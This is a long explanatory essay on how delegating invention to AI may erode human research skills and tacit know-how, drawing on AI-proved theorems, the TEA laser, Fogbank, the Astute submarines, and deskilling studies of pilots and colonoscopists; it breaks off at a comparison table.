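# What human institutions lose when invention itself is delegated to AI

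## What a research community produces besides inventions

Delegated invention is research in which an AI system supplies the main ideas and people set the goal, check the result or publish it. It became common in mathematics and theoretical computer science during 2026, and it has reached parts of software and laboratory science. Universities, patent offices and engineering firms grew up around human inventors. Besides inventions, the work of these inventors produces people who know how to do research, unwritten know-how, results that others have checked, and a shared understanding of why those results hold. Much of this comes from people doing the inventing themselves, so it may shrink when AI takes over that work, even as the number of inventions grows.

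### One delegated result, step by step

On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest way to connect every point of a network, such as towns to be joined by cable when the price of each possible route is known. Computer scientists already had an algorithm that runs in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of links, but it relied on random choices. Deterministic algorithms make no random choices, and the running time of the best one of known speed exceeded linear time by a factor that grows extraordinarily slowly. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a deterministic algorithm and proved it optimal, but could not determine how fast it was. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson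 wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that finding a deterministic linear-time algorithm had been a huge open problem for decades.

Khanna, Putterman and Song supplied it using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", they wrote, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

Their account separates steps of research that often happen together in one person's head. Choosing the question took little effort, because the field had settled on it long before. The model found the idea, and the authors checked and explained it. The result began to gain acceptance within days. Khanna, Putterman and Song had shown that the number of weight comparisons need only grow in proportion to the number of links, and a researcher named Eriksson soon set an explicit ceiling of 944 comparisons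 per link. By the end of the month, Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, had lowered the ceiling to below 5.824 by adapting a technique from the original paper, and had proved that some networks require more than 1.641 per link with any method. Such reuse used to be good evidence that people had absorbed a result, but it is weaker evidence now that a model can do the reusing.

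A research community also trains people. Aaronson mentions that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on the spanning-tree problem. Her work did not produce the theorem, but it presumably taught her which approaches fail and where, and nobody had to fund that knowledge separately.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), by Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, outlines a workflow for laboratory science that includes designing experiments, carrying them out and working out which claims the evidence supports. He adds that researchers may have to return to earlier steps, because an unexpected result may call for a new hypothesis or another look at the literature.

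People and machines divide these steps differently from paper to paper. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), which concerns splitting a network in two by removing links with the least total weight, describes a more mixed collaboration. The author picked the problem and proved a bound for the special case in which every pair of points is linked. GPT-6 Astra then extended the proof to networks in general. Another part of the paper began when a colleague, Paweł Gawrychowski, remarked that an algorithm from his own joint work also worked in this setting, and the author asked the model to try building on it. This is a borderline case of delegated invention, since the model did much of the proving but started from people's ideas.

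Gawrychowski's remark is also a very simple example of knowledge passing between colleagues without being published. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can use and pass on by working together but have not written down or cannot write down, is harder to transfer.

### By-products that nobody had to pay for

Economists speak of joint production when one process yields several goods, as a sheep yields wool and mutton. If synthetic fibre ruins the wool trade, mutton sales have to cover the full cost of the sheep. Research has a similar structure. The months a doctoral student spends on a problem sometimes yield a result. They also yield a more capable student, some know-how for the group, and one more person who has been through the earlier work and might have noticed a mistake in it, all funded by the grant that pays for the result.

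The economics of such learning goes back to *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962). Kenneth Arrow was dissatisfied with theories of growth in which technology improved as time passed. As Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, Arrow was struck by a regularity in aircraft factories. The engineer T. P. Wright had found in 1936 that the labour hours needed for the Nth airframe fall as b × N^(−1/3), where b is the hours needed for the first. On that formula, the eighth airframe takes half the hours of the first, and the thousandth takes a tenth. The factory gained this improvement by building aeroplanes, without having to buy it.

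Arrow also surveyed theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. This conclusion matters more for delegation than the airframe curve does. If AI takes the new problems and leaves people the routine ones, they should learn little, however many hours they work. But checking and simplifying an unfamiliar proof is also a new problem, so Khanna, Putterman and Song may have learned a good deal from doing so. How much people still learn depends on which work they keep. There is no Wright curve for research to settle the question, because research, unlike airframes, doesn't come in units that can be counted.

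Routine laboratory work can also teach people who are new to it. DeBardeleben describes a senior scientist who asks a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and interpret the results. The junior colleague acquires methods and judgement while producing the simulations the senior scientist needs. Repeated contact with failed runs and imperfect data also teaches the newcomer what is normal, which they need to know to recognise an odd result. If AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) take over such work, he argues, institutions will have to develop that judgement deliberately.

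Universities pay for training through lectures and stipends, but a research stipend mostly buys a student's time, which is spent on research. In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026), the cosmologist Roberto Trotta fears that institutions will replace expensive PhD fellowships with far cheaper credits to run AI agents. An institution that counts only research results would see this as a saving.

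### Losing a skill, and never having it

Deskilling is a person's or group's loss of a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a machine does the tasks that used to teach it. The same tool can cause either. A colleague told Trotta that "vibe coding", in which a scientist describes a program in words and a language model writes it, had cut three months of work to a day. The colleague already knew how to write such code unaided and could lose that skill only through disuse, in which case practice might restore it. A student who starts with vibe coding may never write such code unaided, and so would have no earlier skill to restore. A department could therefore have no deskilling among its senior members and still lose the skill when they retire.

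The difference also affects how researchers can measure each loss. They can test an expert before and after a machine arrives, but a newcomer has no earlier skill to test, so they can only compare newcomers who trained with the machine to those who trained without it. Trotta presents both losses as dangers and has not measured either in working scientists. The experiments he cites are about essay writing and creative thinking, and he says only that it seems plausible that their findings apply to scientific reasoning.

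### Knowing that, and knowing why

Verification means establishing that a result is correct, whether or not anyone understands why. Understanding means being able to explain why a result holds and to use its ideas on a new problem. In mathematics the two mostly came together, because referees checked a proof by following it. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written as code, so a result can be verified without anyone understanding it.

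A proof can be verified before anyone understands it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate, but it appeared that no human had understood the proof, Aaronson reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does (assuming, as most experts do, that P ≠ NP). Moshkovitz, who had been working toward a proof for as long as Aaronson had known her, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked the model Astra what one of the proof's central components was supposed to guarantee, and Astra assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the text. She also suspects that a more natural proof may exist, built on a different code, but that insight has not been verified.

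When a proof is correct but nobody can explain it, the research community still has to digest it, which means explaining it, accepting it and building it into the community's textbooks and methods.

Two terms in patent law depend on these human activities. In US law, conception means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, and it determines who is an inventor. It corresponds to the step that Khanna, Putterman and Song left to the machine. The person of ordinary skill is an imagined average practitioner, used to judge whether an invention was obvious and adequately described. This practitioner represents what a field has gained from training and shared know-how, so if those change, the legal standard may change too.

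### How far delegation has gone

By December 2026 delegation has gone furthest where a computer can check the result. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counted about three famous open problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, all without AI, and thirteen in 2026, all with AI, including the Riemann hypothesis (and, more loosely, a candidate theory of quantum gravity). In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of results. DeBardeleben reports that they came from posing about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model. Only a year earlier, Aaronson (quoted in Willison, 2025) thought AI could help a stuck researcher but almost certainly could not write a whole good paper. In software, agents do a large share of the work under human direction. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent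 workdays for every human workday, though that figure measures effort, not progress. In laboratory science people still do most of the work. Robots can already choose, run and analyse experiments within a narrow domain, but most scientific AI systems automate a single task, according to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, and people remain better at physical grounding, tacit experimental understanding and telling important questions from merely tractable ones. Physical tests are also still slow and expensive. Clinical validation of a new drug molecule from an AI agent can take a decade, according to Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026).

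### Why the by-products might matter

People may need the by-products of research for other work. Trotta argues that supervising AI output requires the deep expertise that students acquire through the uncomfortable process of learning to reason like a scientist. Steering research requires a sense of which questions are worth asking. If a supplier withdraws a model, someone has to continue the work without it, and if an error surfaces in a result that others have built on, someone has to trace the damage. DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that capable agents should make choosing and checking easier too, but he argues that reasoning alone cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made or an institution that answers for a decision.

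One can also value the by-products in themselves. Trotta holds that academia's primary aim is to advance knowledge *for humans*, which a correct result that no human understands does not do. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Clément Canonne asks his colleagues, as an open question, whether their field exists to create knowledge for its own sake, to spread it, to teach students to see the world computationally, or to solve problems for society and industry, with most research a sort of "side quest". If solving problems is the whole purpose, the field loses little by delegating, as long as the problems get solved and the answers are correct. But if teaching is a purpose in its own right, excellent theorems don't make up for a year in which students were idle.

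These views lead to different policies. Someone who cares only about usefulness might settle for a modest reserve of experts in the fields that depend on them, and would let it shrink as machines became better at checking. Someone who values understanding for itself would want a community that understands, not just a reserve, however good the machines became at checking.

The long record of skills that people have let go counts against both. As Pagel points out, machines have been better than people at sums for decades, and few mathematicians would want to go back to doing them by hand. King holds that science must become substantially more productive to deal with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and future pandemics, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this. If he is right, keeping research skills alive by having people do work that a machine could do faster would delay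 discoveries.

Arithmetic is a better precedent for some research skills than for others. An office worker who cannot do long division can still catch a faulty calculator with a rough estimate or a second calculator. Errors in scientific code are harder to catch. As Trotta says, writing such code often requires an understanding of the underlying physical and statistical models, and a person needs much the same understanding to notice that the code is wrong. A theorem with a Lean certificate is closer to the calculator case, because people can trust the proof without being able to find it themselves. The usefulness of human proof-finders must then come from helping to explain results and choose the next question.

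## How unwritten know-how is passed on and lost

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how. An experienced chemist may see that a measurement looks wrong before working out why. The historian Michael Aaron Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that Polanyi had political reasons for stressing this. He wanted to protect science from state planning, and if much of what scientists know is too personal to hand over, a ministry cannot manage their research for them.

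The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the word "tacit" covered too much, so in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't, perhaps because it is a secret or because nobody has noticed that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. An engineer can describe the physics, but reading the description won't keep a beginner upright. Collective tacit knowledge exists only in a community. For example, riding a bicycle in traffic takes a feel for local conventions, which people pick up by living among others who follow them.

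A group that has lost know-how would have to recover each kind differently. Experiments can reveal an unstated detail, and practice can restore a physical skill. A research community's sense of what counts as a promising question or a convincing result is harder to recover, because a community has to share it.

### Copying a laser

Collins's best-known evidence comes from the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, which produces powerful pulses by sending an electric discharge across gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. Articles describing it soon appeared, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every successful builder had dealt in person with someone who already had one. Advice from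 go-betweens who had never built one was not enough, and even contact with a successful laboratory often failed if it was brief.

A visit could supply a detail as small as the length of a wire. The lead from the capacitor to the electrode had to be short, but a circuit diagram doesn't show how far apart the parts sit. A builder who copied the layout of a working laser would get the length right, even if neither he nor his host knew that it mattered. Some scientists also kept details out of their papers to hide them from rivals. The number of laboratories was small, but other machines spread in much the same way. In the 1930s, Dennis writes, physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often couldn't build one without a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, despite the many papers his group had published. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimentalists of the decade,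 hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

Know-how can also move from people into equipment. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it. That skill has mostly disappeared, and few biologists miss it, because the machine does the job and its manufacturer can make another.

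### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". They argued that tacit knowledge can be lost because unused skills decay and the people who hold them die, while widely published knowledge would disappear only in a social catastrophe. If building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, a long enough halt in design and production (they suggest two generations) might erase the ability to build them. A government that later wanted the bomb would still have textbooks and diagrams, but it would have to go through something like the original invention again.

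The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, needed far more people than its planners expected. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future scientific director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of design. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was in engineering that the physicists had assumed would be easy, such as moulding high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

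MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers were simulating explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. But the programs left out important physics, the designers said, and a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield counted as "pretty good". They therefore also relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which approximations were safe, which parts of a program to trust, and how a weapon would respond to age or to small differences in manufacture. One designer had tried to put all this into a classified textbook and failed. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working beside senior designers. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country ranged from about fifty to seventy.

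Judgment mattered in the factories as well. Designers at the Livermore laboratory handled 150 to 200 queries a month per weapon system about nicked or scratched parts, because testing or discarding every such part would have cost too much.

MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that these interviews are weaker evidence than they first seem. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs are at risk have reason to call their skills irreplaceable. The designers had also worked mainly on compact weapons, which have less margin for error than larger, cruder bombs.

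So the two looked for evidence in how the bomb spread. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. According to the project's leader, Yuli Khariton, they had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, though their written records had stayed behind. It took five years to make its copy. In 1944 it had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff.

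The durations overstate the case, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, and British officials with other priorities were slow to release skilled staff. The specific difficulties are better evidence. For instance, the British were confident that they understood the explosive lenses that focus the blast on the bomb's core, but they could not stop the lenses from shrinking unevenly as they set.

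Other evidence suggests that the skill needed to build a bomb is not very hard to rebuild. The five overseas programmes that had exploded a bomb by 1995 all seem to have succeeded at their first test. Livermore, founded in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, failed in its first two tests, and the first explosion was so weak that it left the tower under the bomb standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new kind of core, so its failures are weak evidence about how hard copying is. *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, published in Nautilus, describes an experiment in which Livermore recruited three young physicists with no weapons background and asked them to design a credible bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but they were not asked to cast the explosives or machine the metal, which is where the Soviet and British teams had much of their trouble.

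MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that later programmes know the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, and that some of the relevant know-how survives in civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work. They also could not rule out simpler routes to a crude bomb. In a 1995 newspaper version of the argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they added that South Africa had to some extent taken such short cuts. They thought buying equipment helps less than one might expect, since Iraq still needed time to learn to use what it had bought.

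*Repairing Credibility* (2012), by the Los Alamos sociologist Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, offers a partial reply. It describes how American weapons scientists repositioned their expertise after nuclear testing stopped in 1992, basing it more on simulation and on experiments short of a nuclear explosion. On this account, a community that loses its old way of learning can build its authority on other methods instead of waiting for its skills to die out. It is harder to tell whether the new judgment is as good as the old, because the full-scale tests that used to expose designers' mistakes have stopped.

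More recent writers make a milder claim than "uninvention". Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will cause more early failures and make it slower and more expensive. He cites news reports that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, apparently with little effect on how fast Pakistan developed its own. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A weapons programme depends on materials, institutions and political support as well as skill, and a state determined to rebuild one at any cost could probably do so.

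### Fogbank

The United States once lost and then recovered the know-how to make a secret weapons material. The material, code-named Fogbank, is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. *The Fog of War* (Washington Examiner, 2009) reports that the Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989 and stopped because the last warhead was finished. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the weapons, decided to extend the warhead's life and needed more Fogbank.

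*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what followed. NNSA knew from the start that it had a problem, because it had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and the only production facility remaining was a small pilot plant. It considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. The Navy also preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and computer models were not yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave identically.

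NNSA planned to open a new facility in March 2005, which would have left more than two years to relearn the process, but the facility opened about a year late. Staff were supposed to learn the process at a pilot plant in the meantime, but work there stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and did not resume until 2004. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

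The trouble cost NNSA $69 million. It spent $22 million solving the production problems and $23 million developing a substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept the plant that assembles the warheads on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills so that they would not be lost too.

Los Alamos later published an explanation in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, which The War Zone summarises in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* (2020). Staff had rebuilt the process from historical records, but their product was purer than the original, which contained an impurity the warhead needed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not recognised the impurity's importance, so they could not have recorded it as essential or warned a successor about it. The case resembles that of the wire in the TEA laser. One of the original workers might have reproduced the impurity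 out of habit at the new plant, but might not have mentioned it in an interview.

It is debatable how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. GAO blamed much of it on poor management and thought that NNSA might have avoided it by following its own plan. In an August 2009 statement reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said that it had resolved every production problem and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, concluded in *Curating the Stockpile* that recovering the process had only needed some emphasis. The group had an interest in saying so, since supporters of new warheads had used the Fogbank crisis to argue that the old ones could not be maintained. Still, eight years passed between the decision to restart production and the first refurbished warhead.

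### The Astute submarines

Britain's Astute submarine programme involved a much larger body of skill. For decades British submarine designers had moved from one class to the next, and the experienced people on each project led the following one. A long gap in design work followed the Vanguard class, which carries the country's nuclear missiles. The Ministry of Defence awarded the main Astute contract in March 1997 (Scott, *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*).

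RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the programme for the ministry in *Learning from Experience* (2011) and found that design and building skills had atrophied during the gap. The ministry had not foreseen this and had allowed neither time nor money to rebuild them. It had also cut its own professional staff and handed responsibilities to a private sector that was not ready for them. The ministry assumed that three-dimensional design software would save labour and money, but this "proved to be ill founded". The programme eventually brought in help from Electric Boat, an American builder that had kept designing submarines, much as the British laser builders had turned to laboratories with a working laser.

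By 2009 the Astute submarine programme was 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee. The gap in submarine building caused only part of this, as the software, the contract and the ministry's own cuts also contributed. The amount the government later paid to avoid another gap is a better guide to what such skills are worth. After it postponed the replacement of the Vanguard boats in 2010, it slowed the building of the Astute class so that the shipyard would not run out of work. The National Audit Office put the added cost at £200 million, DefenceTalk reported. RAND advised that a gap may still be the right decision, provided that whoever makes it counts the cost of relearning.

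In both programmes the skill faded over years without causing any visible failure, and managers learned how much they had lost only when they tried to use it again. Both recovered it, but this took money and time. These cases may make recovery look easier than it usually is, partly because auditors do not write reports about lost skills that nobody wants back. Here, governments wanted warheads and submarines badly enough to pay for the relearning, and they could still call on chemists, engineers and foreign partners with related skills.

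Delegated invention differs from both cases because the work does not stop. People who read and check new results every week should keep more of their knowledge than the former staff of a closed factory. But steady output can also hide a loss. Bad batches exposed the problem at Y-12, but if a model keeps producing correct theorems, a department may not find out that its members can no longer prove such things themselves until it has to do without the model. Mathematics also puts far more of its knowledge on paper than weapons manufacture does. The knowledge most at risk there is probably closer to the weapon designers' judgment, such as a feel for which approach to a problem is worth another month.

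### When the inventor is an AI

An AI system learns mostly from what people have written, so it seems to be in the same position as a laboratory trying to build a laser from papers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the natural sciences. Researchers rarely report which chemicals vary between suppliers or which protocols need adjusting. In research on solid battery electrolytes, several groups may have tried a family of materials and given up on it without reporting the failure. Letting a model search the literature doesn't help, because this knowledge was never published.

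Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their argument, since a proof assistant can verify a proof or locate the error within seconds. Their argument is therefore weakest in the field where delegation has gone furthest. A system that can test thousands of ideas cheaply can rediscover much of what experts never wrote down. The Soviet bomb team also rediscovered unwritten knowledge by repeating the American experiments, but each attempt was slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

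AI may also be able to capture know-how that people have left unpublished. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which Paul Raccuglia and his co-workers trained a model on previously unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis. The model predicted conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds more successfully than experienced chemists did. Some of the missing knowledge was therefore already in laboratory records. A robotic laboratory could go further and log every temperature, supplier and delay, including those nobody considers important.

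In the Fogbank case, a model trained on the surviving records would have lacked the same information the engineers lacked, and a fully instrumented plant would have caught the impurity only if one of its sensors measured it. But a system that could compare old and new samples and run many small trials might well have found the answer sooner than NNSA did. Explicit theory had also partly made up for the lost craft. By 2007, simulations had improved enough to give scientists more confidence in the substitute material they had set aside in 2000.

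Whether an AI system itself has tacit knowledge depends on which of Collins's kinds is meant. It can clearly hold unstated details. Robots can acquire some bodily skills, though King still considers people better at bench work. Collins doubted that machines could acquire the collective kind, because he thought it required taking part in a society. Language models have weakened that objection by learning many conventions of many communities from text alone. They may still miss conventions that people follow at the bench but never write about.

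A capable model also has know-how that it can't fully put into words, because its abilities are spread over billions of numerical weights that nobody can read. It can explain its reasoning when asked, but so could the weapon designers, and their explanations never added up to a textbook. Khanna, Putterman and Song could publish the idea their model found for the spanning-tree problem, but whatever enabled the model to find it and pass over less promising ideas stayed in the weights.

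Models can even pass on traits in a form people cannot see. In an experiment that Bisht and colleagues describe, Cloud and co-workers (2026) trained one model only on sequences of numbers generated by another. The trained model acquired a systematic tendency of the model that generated the numbers, although no single output revealed it. A tendency is much simpler than a research skill, and nobody has shown that skills spread this way. Still, the result raises the possibility that models could pass on ways of working to other models that people benefit from but never learn.

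Such a tradition would be easy both to preserve and to lose. A company can copy a model's weights exactly, unlike a retired engineer's know-how. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But the stored weights are useful only to someone with permission and suitable hardware to run them. Y-12 lost its expertise over a decade, but a supplier can withdraw a model in a day and cut off every laboratory that depends on it.

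The laboratories would also lose some know-how at the same moment. People who work with a model for months learn where it is reliable and which kinds of confident answers to double-check, much as the weapon designers learned which parts of their programs to trust. That experience may not carry over to the next model. The designers guarded against this by not using a new program until it had correctly predicted the results of earlier tests. A laboratory could similarly keep a private set of solved problems, along with its failed attempts at them, and try each new model on those first.

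## What happens to experts' skills when a machine takes over the task

The Y-12 plant lost its know-how because it stopped making Fogbank. Experts can also lose a skill while production continues, if a machine takes over the part of the work that exercised it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails, so they get little practice at running the plant, and the cases they do handle tend to be hard.

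When a machine takes over a task, the experts who used to do it first lose practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with only a few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. The feel for how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so someone who has only watched the plant for years may end up handling it like a beginner. People also start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. When a fault occurs, the operator has to diagnose it using knowledge they have rarely practiced, with only a rough idea of what the plant has been doing. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that switching from watching to controlling takes time, so the operator may also take over late, and the fault can get worse in the meantime.

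### Pilots and accountants

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they are a good group for studying how it affects experts' skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. According to Inside Science, when the autopilot was off, the pilots steered by hand but still followed the computer's instructions. Without the flight director, which supplies those instructions, they had to work out their course from the instruments. With everything off, they also had to keep track in their heads of where the aircraft was and where it should go.

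The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had mostly survived. They had more trouble with the mental side of flying, including deciding what to do next and recognising failures. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade, so the result supports only half of her prediction. That half is the more worrying one for research, because most research skills are mental.

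Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggested that whether pilots keep such skills may depend on how actively they stay engaged. If so, people can practice their skills while supervising a machine, at least if they think through the task themselves.

Sixteen pilots is a small group, and nobody had tested them before they got used to automation, so some of their errors may only show that flying without a map is hard. But skill decay is the more likely explanation, because Prophet found in the 1970s that pilots returning from a break kept well-learned control skills, while mental skills, such as carrying out procedures from memory, deteriorated within months.

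In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as he recounts in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). These were everyday procedures, not the rare emergencies that concerned Bainbridge, and the firm had no reason to notice the loss of skill while the system was running. The study covers only one group, and it isn't surprising that they forgot tasks they hadn't done for ten years.

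### A fall in detection in Poland

There is better data on colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, because a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. Software can now mark suspected growths on the video during the examination.

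Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for 27.6 years on average.

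The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. When the doctors used the software, the rate was 25.3 per cent, higher than they managed without it in those months but no higher than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the many trials in which AI raised detection overstated its benefit if the same doctors also did the unaided examinations and had become worse at them.

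The study has serious weaknesses, several of which are listed in the paper itself. The trial assigned AI and non-AI days at random, but the before-and-after comparison could not be randomised, and more than the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer adenomas. The most helpful data here would be withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctor spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, but the study has none, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial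 Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

Chance could also explain part of the fall. The doctors averaged fewer than 100 unaided examinations each, and the gastroenterologist Rajiv Bhuta said in The Hospitalist that his own rate might vary by 8 per cent or more in a sample that small. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women, but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the fourteen men, and the men's fall could easily be due to chance. The rate also fell most at the centre where it had started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones.

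It is also unclear whether the doctors missed anything serious. They found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and the drop in the total number of adenomas, from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, was not statistically significant. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) consider this pattern hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. But it would be consistent with a loss of attention, since a doctor who looks less carefully will probably miss the small growths first.

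Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and Osmani wondered whether the doctors had simply changed their habits rather than lost skill. An earlier eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues suggests the same, since people's eyes travelled less far across the image when they had AI help. Similarly, a driver used to relying on lane-keeping may watch the road less closely in a car without it, but still know how to drive.

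van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's own title, prefer to call this "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may put their effort into exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. That is harmless, they argue, as long as the hospital preserves the unaided skills it needs when the software fails. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating. They also cite a 2016 aviation study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation weakens pilots' manual skills, so researchers disagree even about the skills that Casner's pilots had mostly kept.

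### No clear loss in Norway or Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues expected the doctors to learn from AI and still find more growths after losing it than they had before using it.

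| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

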